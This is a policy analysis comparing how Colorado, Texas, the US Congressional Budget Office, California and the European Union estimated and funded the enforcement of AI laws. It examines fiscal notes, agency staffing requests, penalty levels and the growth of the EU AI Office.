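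The best defence of the notes is that a fiscal analyst's job is to say what a bill obliges the state to spend. If the bill doesn't oblige the attorney general to bring any cases, the analyst is right to assume none, and adding the cost of 20 investigations would be making policy. Legislators who want 20 investigations can require them in the bill or appropriate money for them.

The defence accurately describes what the notes are for, which means legislators shouldn't read a zero as a finding that enforcement is cheap or that it will happen. Printing a cost per case and letting legislators choose how many cases to fund would be a modest improvement. If a case took two person-years of an assistant attorney general's time, as in the invented example of the agency with eight staff, it would cost about $231,000 in salary at the rate in Colorado's notes. The legislature's appropriation for SB 26-189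 would pay for a fifth of that.

### Texas put a price on cases

Texas's AI law, *H.B. No. 149*, took effect on 1 January 2026 and prohibits a list of practices, such as developing an AI system with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material. Its enforcement provisions resemble Colorado's. Only the attorney general can enforce the prohibitions, and must run an online complaints page and give violators 60 days to fix a problem before suing. People harmed by a violation can't sue under the act. Penalties run from $10,000 for a violation the firm could have fixed to $200,000 for one it could not, plus up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues. As in Colorado, the attorney general does not have to bring a case.

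Yet the estimate was enormous by Colorado's standards. Texas Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025), written just before the bill's final vote, put the cost to the state at $24.9 million over two years. Some of that was for a "regulatory sandbox", a programme in which firms can test AI systems with some legal protection. The attorney general's share, before staff benefits and office costs, comes to about $15.1 million:

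- $1.27 million a year for 12 FTE, made up of four lawyers and eight others, including data analysts, a programmer and an investigator
- $4 million a year for outside experts, such as machine learning engineers, to help investigate cases and testify in court
- about $4.1 million in the first year for the complaints page, case management software and equipment
- smaller sums for project management and for running the systems

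After the first two years, the attorney general would need about $5.3 million a year. Three-quarters of that would go to the experts, who would cost more than three times as much as the salaries of all 12 employees. Colorado's fiscal notes include no money for technical expertise, although an investigator there may have to work out whether a hiring tool "materially influenced" a decision.

Texas has roughly five times Colorado's population. Its yearly figure divided by five would still be about $1 million, compared with zero in Colorado.

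The gap probably has more to do with what the two attorneys general asked for than with the two laws. The Texas analysts present the figures as what the attorney general's office "indicates" it needs. The office has an incentive to ask for a lot, so $5.3 million isn't a neutral measure of what enforcement costs. In March 2025, the Texas Legislative Budget Board estimated the cost of the original bill at $27.9 million. By May, the office had cut its staff request from 15 FTE to 12 but hadn't changed its request for experts.

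Texas analysts don't always find a cost. On SB 668, a bill about disclosing information on AI, the Texas Legislative Budget Board wrote in April 2025 that any costs "could be absorbed using existing resources". The board consulted only the attorney general's office. Like Colorado's analysts, the Texas analysts gave no estimate of fines under HB 149, because they didn't know how large the penalties would be or when the money would arrive.

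A bill's opponents can quote a high estimate against it. The advocacy group Texas Policy Research wrote on its *HB 149* page that the bill carried "a significant cost to the state" of about $25 million. The House still passed the bill by 146 votes to 3 and accepted the Senate's amendments by 121 to 17, and no senator voted against it.

One reason may be that legislators could pass the law without paying for it. Section 9 releases a state agency from any mandatory duty under the act in a year when the legislature hasn't specifically appropriated money for that duty. The agency may still do the work with other funds. If it doesn't, it must certify this to the budget board and include an estimate of the cost in its next budget request. California has no such release for the incident reports that its Office of Emergency Services must review under SB 53. The Texas clause releases agencies only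 from their own duties, such as building the complaints page. The attorney general can still sue, and firms still have to obey the law.

The budget then funded part of the estimated cost. The Texas Senate's *Suspending limitations on the conference committee jurisdiction for S.B. 1* (2025) contains text that negotiators wanted to add to the 2026–27 budget. The text gives the Department of Information Resources, which runs the sandbox, $7.4 million and 9 FTE over two years if HB 149 or either of two other AI bills becomes law, but it specifies no money for the attorney general. The attorney general's office might still pay for the work from its general budget, which includes more than $210 million a year in general revenue and 4,270 FTE.

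Texas estimated the cost of enforcement most fully, and it also has the largest visible gap between the estimate and the money provided. Colorado's legislature gave the Department of Law nothing when the estimate was zero, and the full amount when the estimate was $56,286. Measured by the shortfall against the estimate, Colorado's AI laws are fully funded and the Texas law is badly underfunded. Even so, a Texas attorney general with a few AI specialists on staff could enforce far more than a Colorado department that has to fit AI cases around its other work.

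### Congress: $4 million a bill

The Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) approach to consumer protection bills falls between those of Colorado and Texas. The CBO does estimate enforcement costs, but its estimates hardly vary from one bill to the next.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the clearest AI case. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated deepfakes, and requires online platforms to remove such images when a victim asks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces the removal requirement. The Congressional Budget Office's *Commerce and Consumer Regulatory Legislation* (2025) estimated that guidance and enforcement would cost the FTC $4 million over 2025–2030.

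The same document covers five other bills that the FTC would enforce. They concern:

- smart devices with hidden microphones or cameras
- ticket prices
- hotel fees
- labels on disposable wipes
- fraud warnings on dating sites

CBO's estimate for each of them is also $4 million. It based all six estimates on the cost of similar requirements, and in most cases on information from the FTC.

A figure that is the same for wipes and for deepfakes can't depend much on how many firms a law covers, how hard violations are to find, or how tempting they are, although rounding to the nearest million hides some variation. It looks like the cost of a standard package of some guidance and a little monitoring by a small team. In the formula C = F + N × s × c, the estimate covers F and a token amount for cases. If the FTC does assign a similar small team to each new law, the figure may be a fair forecast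 of what the agency will spend, but Congress can't learn from it what it would cost to make platforms comply.

The $4 million works out to at most $800,000 a year for the whole country. The Texas attorney general asked for more than six times as much to enforce a broader law in one state.

CBO admits more uncertainty than Colorado's analysts do. It says it can't tell how far platforms will break the rules, whether the FTC will pursue them, or how long cases would take. Even so, it expects the act to bring in less than $500,000 in penalties over the decade to 2035. A single large settlement could exceed that, so CBO comes close to assuming that platforms will comply.

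For some of the other bills, CBO had evidence of compliance, which it used to estimate what the bills would cost firms. Makers of wipes already follow similar laws in California, Illinois and several other states, and most ticket sellers already show the full price in advance. Colorado's analysts could have looked for similar evidence about employers and lenders before assuming that they would obey, although there were few comparable AI laws in 2024.

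| | Colorado SB 24-205 | Colorado SB 26-189 | Texas HB 149 | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | FTC |
| Estimated new cost to the enforcer | $0 | $56,286, in one year | About $15.1 million over two years, before benefits | $4 million over 2025–2030 |
| Estimated new staff for the enforcer | None | 0.4 FTE | 12 FTE | Not stated |
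| Estimated income from penalties | Not estimated | Not estimated | Not estimated | Under $500,000 over ten years |

### "Subject to appropriation"

CBO adds that the FTC's spending under the TAKE IT DOWN Act would be "subject to the availability of appropriated funds", which means the FTC can spend the $4 million only if Congress later provides the money in a budget. Direct spending, by contrast, needs no further vote. For example, criminal fines under the act go into a fund for crime victims, and the government can spend them from there. CBO's estimate assumes that Congress will provide the necessary amounts every year, but it doesn't commit Congress to doing so.

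Federal pay-as-you-go rules, which are meant to stop new laws from adding to the deficit, apply to direct spending and revenue but not to spending subject to appropriation. The Congressional Budget Office's *S. 1829, STOP CSAM Act of 2025* (2025) estimates that a child safety bill would increase spending subject to appropriation by $161 million over five years, while its effects on direct spending and revenue would change the deficit by less than $500,000 in either direction. CBO sometimes doesn't estimate spending subject to appropriation at all, as in its review of a bill on orbital debris (Congressional Budget Office, 2024).

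A bill's sponsors therefore have little to gain from a careful estimate of enforcement costs. They don't have to find savings elsewhere to pass the bill, whether the FTC would need $4 million or $40 million, and passing it doesn't give the agency the money.

An estimate can also have less influence if it comes late. According to IAPP's *Take It Down Act*, the president signed the act on 19 May 2025, but CBO's document on the House version of the bill is dated 27 June.

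Platforms had a year to prepare, and the FTC began enforcing their duties on 19 May 2026. That month CyberScoop's *Here’s how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act* reported that experts had questions about the agency's resources and priorities. The $4 million figure doesn't settle those questions, because Congress normally gives the FTC one sum a year for all its work and the commission's leaders decide how much of it goes to deepfakes.

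## From an agency's estimate to its budget: California's frontier AI law

Congress gives the FTC one yearly sum, so the federal budget doesn't show how much of it went to a new law. California's departments ask for money law by law, and the legislature votes on each request. So we can follow SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, from the first official estimate of its cost in August 2025 to the money that became available in July 2026.

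### Eight positions and $2 million a year

The August version of SB 53 gave most of the work to the Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs. The department would have built the channel for reports of critical safety incidents, reviewed every report from a developer and published a yearly summary. From 2030 it would also have received summaries of independent audits. It could have updated the definition of a large developer by regulation and sued developers and their auditors.

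Staff of the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025), which examines what bills would cost the state, reported for a 20 August hearing that the department expected to need about $1.1 million in the 2025–26 budget year and $2 million in each later year. The first figure is probably lower because the law would start on 1 January, halfway through the budget year.

The money would pay for eight positions in the department's Consumer Protection Section (attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries) and for outside consultants. The department said it could not implement the bill without an appropriation. Colorado's Department of Law, by contrast, apparently accepted that it could take on an AI law without additional funding.

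The Government Operations Agency estimated that planning CalCompute, the public computing cluster, would cost $2.5 million, but it couldn't break the figure down. The committee's staff gave their own range, from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars to the low millions. They didn't estimate the total that the Labor Commissioner would spend on whistleblower cases or that the courts would spend on lawsuits, only that an hour of courtroom time costs about $1,000. They called the cost unknown but "potentially significant". Colorado's analysts had dealt with the same uncertainty by assuming that firms would obey the law.

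### The suspense file

A bill expected to cost this much goes to the suspense file, where California's two appropriations committees hold costly bills and then decide on all of them together. The Senate's threshold has long been only $50,000 from the state's General Fund or $150,000 from any fund, so nearly every bill that creates work for an agency ends up there.

The Senate committee had 285 bills on its agenda on 18 August 2025, and three were cheap enough to skip the suspense file, according to CalMatters' hearing transcript, *Senate Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025). The chair, Anna Caballero, said the committee would decide on the others within two weeks, and that a bill left in the file goes no further. She warned that members would look "very, very critically" at future costs because the state expected to need cuts. The committees often hold roughly a quarter to a third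 of the bills, usually without giving reasons, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a bill died because it was too expensive or because it had powerful opponents.

The file gives everyone involved reasons other than accuracy to care about the estimate. An agency that dislikes a bill can hurt its chances by quoting a high cost, and one that quotes a low cost to help a bill pass may be held to that figure.

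Opponents learn to present their objections as costs. The first bill on the agenda that day, AB 495, was about which adults may make decisions for a child in a parent's place. Its critics cared about parental rights, but Caballero wanted testimony only on cost. So Greg Burt of the California Family Council argued that the bill was unconstitutional and that taxpayers would have to pay for the lawsuits. Caballero thanked him for sticking to the fiscal side.

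Sponsors, meanwhile, have a reason to remove duties from their bills. State senator Scott Wiener's earlier frontier AI bill, SB 1047, came out of the Assembly's committee in August 2024 with amendments that dropped a planned regulatory division and kept a smaller state board. Critics in the AI industry had wanted the division gone for reasons unrelated to the state's budget, so the committee stage was partly a chance to bargain over policy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. In the part of his veto message that the Assembly committee's staff later quoted, he objected that the bill regulated models by their size and ignored how people used them, and he didn't mention cost. Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, did not include a board.

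SB 53's cost of $2 million a year was far over the threshold, but the Assembly committee still passed it by 11 votes to 1. The bill evidently had enough political support to pass despite its cost.

### The bill changed, and the price went up

The Assembly amended SB 53 on 5 September, 24 days before Newsom signed it. According to a floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025), the amendments:

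- moved the incident reports from the Department of Justice to the Office of Emergency Services
- dropped the independent audits
- replaced the attorney general's power to update definitions with yearly advice from the Department of Technology
- raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million

The same analysis gives new cost estimates. The Office of Emergency Services might need an amount "in the low millions of dollars annually", and perhaps a significant one-time sum to set up the reporting channel. The Department of Technology might need hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The estimate for the Department of Justice no longer includes the eight positions. Its costs are now listed as unknown, but would be at least in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars if it hired anyone to enforce the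 law.

As in Colorado's fiscal notes, the analysts could estimate the cost of work the law required, but not of a power the department could choose whether to use. By September the department was no longer responsible for the reporting system and mainly had the power to sue. The analysts wrote that the cost would depend largely on whether the attorney general used that power.

These amendments look more like concessions on policy than an effort by the sponsor to lower the cost by cutting duties. After the changes, two more agencies had work to do, and the likely total cost was no lower than before. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wrote that they appreciated the recent improvements, though they still opposed the bill unless it was changed further.

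### What the 2026–27 budget provided

A California department that wants more money submits a budget change proposal to the state's Department of Finance. Approved proposals go into the governor's budget in January, and legislative subcommittees review them in the spring.

The Department of Justice asked for $2,204,000 in 2026–27 and $2,137,000 a year afterwards, according to a subcommittee agenda from the Assembly Budget Committee (2026). The request covered eight positions, the same number as in August 2025. These staff would review whistleblower complaints, report on them to the legislature each year, and enforce the act. The department also expected to spend $250,000 on consultants with "deep technical expertise". The agenda doesn't divide the eight positions among the tasks.

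The Office of Emergency Services asked for $618,000 a year and two positions. In the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), staff wrote that most requests for carrying out new laws were roughly in line with earlier estimates, but this one was not. The governor's administration had told them that late amendments kept the office's costs out of the earlier analysis. That isn't quite right, since the September floor analysis did include a rough figure, though the office itself may never have supplied one.

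Both houses accepted the two requests unchanged. The table compares the estimates with the outcome described in the Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026).

| | Estimate, August 2025 | Estimate, September 2025 | 2026–27 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | $2 million a year, 8 positions | Unknown; at least low hundreds of thousands if it hires | $2.2 million, 8 positions |
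| Office of Emergency Services | No role | Perhaps low millions a year | $618,000, 2 positions |
| Department of Technology | No role | Perhaps hundreds of thousands a year | 1 position, plus $360,000 once |
| CalCompute planning | $2.5 million in total | $2.5 million in total | No item |
| Labor Commissioner | Unknown | Unknown | No item |

The Department of Justice has no shortfall against either estimate. It received 10% more than it had forecast in August, even though the law now gave it fewer duties. SB 53 costs the two main agencies about $2.8 million a year, more than a third above the $2 million that the Department had expected to spend doing both jobs itself, because moving the incident reports added a second team without shrinking the first.

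The Office of Emergency Services got all the money it requested, but the request was well below what the legislature's analysts had estimated. The difference therefore arose before legislators could refuse any of the money. The Department of Finance could have cut either agency's request before January, but that would not appear in the legislature's papers.

Legislators refused other requests that spring. They cut $5 million and 22 positions from the funding for AB 288, a 2025 labour relations law, leaving $500,000. They also rejected a proposal to let a legal aid fund spend more on administration. The SB 53 requests got less scrutiny. The Senate subcommittee listed them in March as items that nobody would present, and in May put them on a vote-only calendar. The sums requested were small parts of very large budgets. The Department of Justice, for example, has $1.4 billion for the year.

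CalCompute received no funding, so its section of the law remains inactive. The budget gives the Labor Commissioner's parent department extra staff or money for several other laws passed in 2025 but none for SB 53, so any whistleblower cases will have to compete with the department's existing work.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), but these allocations don't start until July. The Department of Justice had expected to need $1.1 million before then. Unless it got that money some other way, it either did six months of work it had said it couldn't absorb or left some of that work undone.

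### Informed by the workload, or padded?

An agency's estimate might be the best available forecast, because the agency knows how long its lawyers take to build a case, or it might be a way to get more staff. SB 53 provides some evidence for each reading.

The strongest sign of padding is that the department requested eight positions both before and after its duties shrank. In August, the eight included IT specialists, and the department was going to build a reporting system and review the reports it received. By January, another agency had that job, the audits had been dropped, and fewer companies counted as large developers.

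The cost per position looks reasonable, though. Without the consultants, the request comes to about $244,000 each. For AB 853, a law on labelling AI-generated content, the department asked for four positions at about $300,000 each, but that figure may include some outside help.

The $250,000 for consultants looks low, if anything. To enforce AB 56, a law on social media warning labels, the department expected to pay experts $500 to $1,000 an hour. At those rates, the money would buy 250 to 500 hours, or roughly six to twelve weeks of one person's time. One serious investigation of a frontier model could use that up. The Texas attorney general wanted 16 times as much for experts, though for a much broader law.

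The simplest explanation is that the department wanted a team of eight for frontier AI, and that the list of tasks only loosely determined that number. The number could still be right, because a team that may have to sue some of the richest companies in the world needs several lawyers, no matter who reads the incident reports. But if so, the August figure did not really measure the workload, and legislators who thought it did would have expected it to fall in September.

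The Office of Emergency Services may have the opposite problem, because its two employees must do all the reporting work that the law gives the office. Their first yearly report is due by 1 January 2027. The work may be manageable in an ordinary year. If ten developers had to file quarterly risk summaries, the office would get 40 a year. A serious incident would be much harder for two people to handle, although the office also houses the state's cybersecurity centre and could borrow staff from it. The same budget gives the office $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations, which is more than it gets for frontier AI, but there are hundreds of cities and counties and only a few frontier developers.

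The office has underestimated costs before. It expected a new 911 system to cost $132 million over five years and be finished by 2022. The state has spent $456.6 million on it since 2019, and the office now expects to finish in 2030. Big technology projects often overrun, so this is weak evidence about a two-person team, but it shows that agencies don't always ask for too much. At the March hearing on the office's budget, recorded in CalMatters' *Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Subcommittee No. 5* (2026), Senator Kelly Seyarto urged agencies to be honest about their needs and did not want to be thanked for giving them $10 when they needed $100.

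Records of past work could help settle the question. When the Department of Justice asked for more money to fight the federal government in court, it could show that its staff had spent 92,212 hours and about $20.4 million on such work in 2024–25, more than its budget for the following year would cover. A new law has no such records. If the department logs its hours on SB 53, legislators will be able to check in a year or two whether eight people was too many or too few, though permanent funding means nothing will require them to check.

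### Eight people and a $1 million penalty

The budget appears to cover the Department of Justice's duties. Whether it is enough to deter a frontier developer depends on how many cases eight people can bring.

In another request, the department asked for two lawyers, a legal secretary and some consultants to pursue illegal online gambling. It expected them to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years, which works out at 4.5 to 9 person-years per case. At that rate, eight people working only on SB 53 cases could complete roughly one or two a year.

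The invented agency in the second section also had eight staff and five developers to watch, but its cases took only two person-years each. With the gambling figures, the yearly chance of a case against any one developer falls from 0.8 to between 0.18 and 0.36. At a penalty of $1 million, a violator should expect to lose $180,000 to $360,000 a year, less than the $500,000 it saves in the example.

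The July version of SB 53 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for the worst violations. At that level, the expected loss would be $1.8 million to $3.6 million, several times the saving. On these assumptions, the September cut in the maximum penalty weakened deterrence more than any plausible change in staffing could have. To make up for the cut by hiring, the department would need between 11 and 23 people working only on cases.

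The assumptions are shaky. Cases against frontier developers might go faster than those against gambling operators, who try to hide, because the developers publish their frameworks and have known addresses. The cases might also go slower, because the developers can afford better lawyers. One case can involve several violations, each with its own penalty. A $1 million fine is small for a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the company may care much more about the bad publicity of a lawsuit. If so, the department needs enough staff to credibly threaten one well-publicised case, and eight people may be enough.

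## The EU's staffing forecast for the AI Act and what followed

European governments had much less information about enforcement staffing than California legislators considering SB 53, who could read that the state's Department of Justice wanted eight positions. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it forecast that each member state would need between one and 25 people to enforce it, and that the EU level would need ten. By the summer of 2026, the Commission had more than 140 people in its AI Office, and six of the 27 member states had not named any authority to enforce the Act.

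### One to 25 people per country

To enforce the AI Act, each member state funds a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the private bodies that must check some high-risk systems before they go on sale. The EU budget pays only for EU staff, so most of the cost the Commission forecast in 2021 would fall on national budgets.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) covers the costs of public authorities in less than a page. The Commission assumed that member states would build on their existing regulators, so its forecast went as low as one full-time equivalent. In a footnote, it compared its forecast range with the staff of data protection authorities, who numbered 20 to 60 in small member states, 150 to 250 in big ones and 700 in Germany.

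A big country at the top of the range would supervise AI with between a tenth and a sixth of the staff that supervised personal data, and the Commission gave no reason for the difference. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the AI figures are for staff added to existing agencies and the data protection figures are for whole agencies.

The Commission was far more exact about firms' compliance costs, which it covered in about five pages. It relied on a supporting study that used the Standard Cost Model, a method that lists the tasks a rule creates, estimates the hours each one takes and multiplies them by an hourly wage. For an average AI system, the study estimated €2,763 for meeting the data requirements, €4,390 for documentation and €3,627 for giving information to users. The Commission rounded the total down to about €10,000, then took off roughly a third because firms would do some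 of this work anyway. That left €6,000 to €7,000 for a system that costs €170,000 to develop. For all high-risk systems in the EU, it expected compliance to cost between €100 million and €500 million by 2025, plus around €100 million for outside checks.

The same method works for a regulator, because a regulator's tasks and wages are no harder to list than a firm's, but the Commission didn't apply it to the national authorities.

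The Commission also gave the same staffing range, 1 to 25, for nearly all the possible laws it compared, which ran from a voluntary label to binding rules for every AI system. Its estimate of firms' compliance costs, by contrast, rose from at most €500 million if the law covered only high-risk systems to about €3 billion if it covered all of them. In the formula C = F + N × s × c, the staffing range is a guess at the fixed cost F and does not account for N. The US Congressional Budget Office's flat $4 million per consumer bill has the same defect.

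The Commission expected AI investment in the EU to reach €30 billion to €65 billion by 2025 and thought that 5% to 15% of systems would be high-risk. At €170,000 per system, that implies roughly 9,000 to 57,000 new high-risk systems a year. If each of the 27 member states hired 25 people, each official would oversee 13 to 85 new systems a year. If each state hired one, that official would oversee more than 300. Inspectors don't need to look at every system, but these workloads are too far apart for one forecast to describe both well.

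Governments had no account of what they would get at each end of the Commission's range. The Commission had reasonable grounds for keeping the range wide, since it can't tell a government how to organise its inspectors, nobody yet knew the final text, and a single figure would have been falsely precise. But its case for the law depended on adequate enforcement. It rated binding rules for high-risk systems as effective partly because national authorities with "adequate financial and technical resources" would check the market. It counted the benefits of that enforcement while leaving the cost uncertain by a factor of 25.

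### Ten posts at EU level

Commission proposals come with a financial statement, the EU's nearest equivalent to a fiscal note, which covers only the EU's own budget. In the statement for the AI Act, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)206* (2024), the Commission requested ten posts and about €1.77 million a year, plus an initial €1 million for a public database of high-risk systems.

Only five of the ten posts were for work with the member states. Four administrators and an assistant would prepare 13 to 16 meetings, draft reports, work on changes to the list of high-risk uses and keep in touch with national authorities. The other five posts would go to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions and would also supervise the AI systems those institutions develop. The impact assessment also gives a figure of ten but assigns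 all ten to the secretariat for meetings of national regulators, which is twice the coordination staff the Commission planned to fund.

None of this required new money. The Commission planned to fill the posts with staff it already employed or could move from other work, and to add more if the yearly budget allowed. Colorado's analysts made the same assumption about their attorney general.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021), which reviews the Commission's impact assessments before a proposal goes ahead, rejected the first draft after a meeting in December 2020. One of its three main criticisms concerned the cost to firms. The draft didn't show how large the fixed costs were for regulated systems, or whether they would keep small companies out of the market. Further down, the board asked the Commission in one sentence to expand on the costs of public authorities.

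The Commission resubmitted the assessment in February 2021 with a forecast of 1 to 25 people per member state and five at EU level. The board approved it but complained that the Commission still hadn't clearly justified its cost figures or named their sources, and again raised concerns about small firms. By April the EU-level forecast had risen from five to ten, probably because the Commission added the Data Protection Supervisor's posts, while the range for member states stayed the same.

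Both rounds of review therefore pushed the Commission to put more work into compliance costs, which were already the best documented part of the assessment. Yet the board's reviewers, who had read the whole draft, couldn't tell where the cost figures came from, so a precise figure such as €2,763 may be less reliable than it looks beside a staffing range of 1 to 25.

### From ten posts to more than 140

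The 2021 proposal did not include the AI Office. Legislators added rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations and gave the office the job of enforcing them. In mid-2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. On 28 July, Stan (2026) gave a figure of 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* for what is probably the same unit. The difference may come from vacancies or from who counts as staff.

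Many of the other 100 don't enforce anything. On the European Commission's organisation chart, the office has units for regulation and safety but also for robotics, innovation policy, and health and life science.

In November 2025 the European Commission asked for more staff in its *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a proposal to amend the Act. The amendments would make the AI Office, instead of the national authorities, responsible for AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own developer, and for AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission estimated that the new tasks would take 53 full-time equivalents. The office could move 15 people from other work and would need 38 more. The cost would be about €7.7 million in 2027, more than four times what the 2021 statement had allowed each year for the whole EU level.

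The money would again come from elsewhere in the budget, mostly from the Digital Europe Programme, which funds the development and use of AI, among other things. Paying the enforcers would therefore leave less money for subsidies to the industry they supervise. The AI Act has no equivalent of the fee that large platforms pay towards their own supervision under the EU's Digital Services Act.

The Commission wrote in the same document that the office had enough staff for its existing duties. This claim was untested, because the office had no power at the time to compel anyone to do anything. Christoph (2026) disagrees with it in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calling the office significantly under-resourced for its mandate. He cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size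 of the present safety unit.

| Date | Staff | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 5 | EU-level posts in the draft impact assessment |
| April 2021 | 10 | EU-level posts in the published proposal, half of them at the European Data Protection Supervisor |
| November 2025 | 53 | The AI Office's new tasks under the Omnibus, 38 of them additional posts |
| Mid-2026 | More than 140 | The whole AI Office |
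| Mid-2026 | 36 to just over 40 | Its safety unit |
| By 2030 | At least 160 | Supervisors of general-purpose models, as Pour Demain recommends |

### How much of the gap is a forecasting error?

Comparing ten with 140 would exaggerate the error in the 2021 forecast. The 140 include a safety unit, which enforces rules that weren't in the proposal, and innovation units, which would exist without the AI Act.

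The 53 posts are harder to interpret because the Omnibus mainly moves work from national authorities to the EU level. In 2021 the Commission expected national authorities to supervise these systems. It noted that national budgets would now have less to pay for, but it didn't estimate the saving. It also listed the tasks it now thinks supervision requires: getting the documentation, datasets and sometimes the source code of high-risk systems, supervising tests in real conditions, handling incidents and complaints, and imposing penalties. Three of the 53 people would run a regulatory sandbox, as Texas plans to do. The other 50 would do everything else for this one group of systems.

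A national authority has much the same list of tasks for every other AI system in its country. One person can't do all that, whatever agency they join, so the bottom of the 2021 range looks too low, except perhaps for a very small state with strong existing inspectors. The top may be right, but there is no way to check yet, because the rules on high-risk systems haven't started to apply.

The remaining forecast, of five people to run meetings and policy, can't be checked either, because Virkkunen's reply, as reported, gave a separate number only for the safety unit. The evidence for a large error at EU level is much weaker than it appears from the headline numbers.

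The Commission's incentives also differed between the two estimates. In 2021 it was estimating a cost that governments would bear, and it needed their votes to pass the law. In 2025 it was estimating its own needs and asking for posts. The first figure may have been low and the second high because the Commission was arguing its own case, or because it had learned more about AI in four and a half years.

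### Authorities that governments were slow to name

Article 70 of the AI Act requires each member state to give its authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources, including enough permanent staff with a deep understanding of AI. It doesn't say how many is enough. States must report to the Commission on these resources every two years, and the Commission passes the reports to a board of national representatives. The Act doesn't require anyone to publish the reports, so outsiders can't easily compare what governments spend.

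The first of these reports was due on 2 August 2025, also the deadline for naming the authorities. Many governments therefore had to assess the resources of bodies they hadn't yet chosen. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the preparations, found that most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline, and that many had announced nothing or hadn't yet put their choice into law.

Marcelin notes that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states. According to the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine states had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority as of 17 June. Another 12 had named one of the two, made an announcement or had a bill pending, and six had named neither. At the end of July, when enforcement was about to begin, the Commission was still reminding governments to designate their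 authorities and give them enough money.

It is unclear how much of this is about money. Naming an authority costs almost nothing, but a government has to decide which ministry or regulator gets the job, and usually has to pass a law. In the draft plans covered by the 2025 study, governments tended to split market surveillance among several bodies, which means more negotiation. By June 2026 every member state had done a related and easier task, listing the bodies that protect fundamental rights, most of which already existed. Organisational problems would explain this pattern at least as well as a shortage of funds.

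Once an authority exists, it needs money and skilled staff. In its Omnibus proposal, the Commission wrote that member states had trouble securing specialised staff, and gave this as a reason for moving some of their work to the AI Office. A bigger budget only partly solves that problem if specialists are scarce or can earn far more at the companies they would supervise.

### Why the high-risk rules moved

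The rules on high-risk AI systems are the largest part of the Act for ordinary firms. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit, and a year later to AI built into regulated products. The Omnibus delayed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

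The Commission blamed the delay on the late setup of national authorities and conformity assessment bodies (the private organisations that check systems before sale), and on a lack of technical standards, guidance and compliance tools. It didn't rank these causes, but its proposal suggests that it gave more weight to the missing standards and support than to the missing authorities. It wanted the rules to start once standards and other support for firms were available, with the new dates as a backstop. Its summary didn't tie the start to whether a country had an enforcer.

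Missing authorities probably mattered more for products that need an outside check than for systems their developers can assess themselves. For most of the listed uses, the developer assesses its own system before selling it. It needs a standard to measure the system against, but it can do the work without official supervision. When a product needs an outside check, only a notifying authority can approve the body that does it. In a country with no such authority, local bodies can't get approval, and a developer that wants to comply may have to look abroad. The Omnibus tries to ease this by letting a checking body apply once for approval under both the AI Act and older product laws.

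Political pressure played a part too. The Omnibus belongs to a broader effort to cut the cost of regulation, and the Commission expected it to save between €297 million and €433 million. Virkkunen had earlier opposed delaying the Act but insisted that standards and authorities had to be in place, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. The Commission's case for postponement depended mainly on the missing standards, and would have been nearly as strong if the authorities had been complete.

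Legislators postponed some of the AI Act's duties partly because public authorities weren't ready, so missing capacity helped stop part of the law from binding. This differs from Becker's model, in which firms compare the fine with the chance of getting caught. In Colorado, too, a lack of preparation got in the way, as unfinished rules were one of the obstacles to enforcing SB 24-205.

The Act's bans on harmful practices, such as unfair social scoring, weren't postponed, and neither was the duty to tell people when they are talking to a machine. National authorities have had to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, except where the AI Office or the European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). In a country that hasn't named an authority, someone harmed by a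 banned system has no market surveillance authority to complain to.

### A year of duties without an enforcer

Developers of general-purpose models had to comply with their part of the Act from 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines began a year later. The Commission planned to cover the gap with qualified alerts from its panel of independent scientists. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the alert system would operate from August 2025.

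The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so for ten of the twelve months the panel had no members who could send an alert. Finding 60 experts takes some administrative work but not a large budget, so slow administration seems a more likely cause of the delay than a lack of money.

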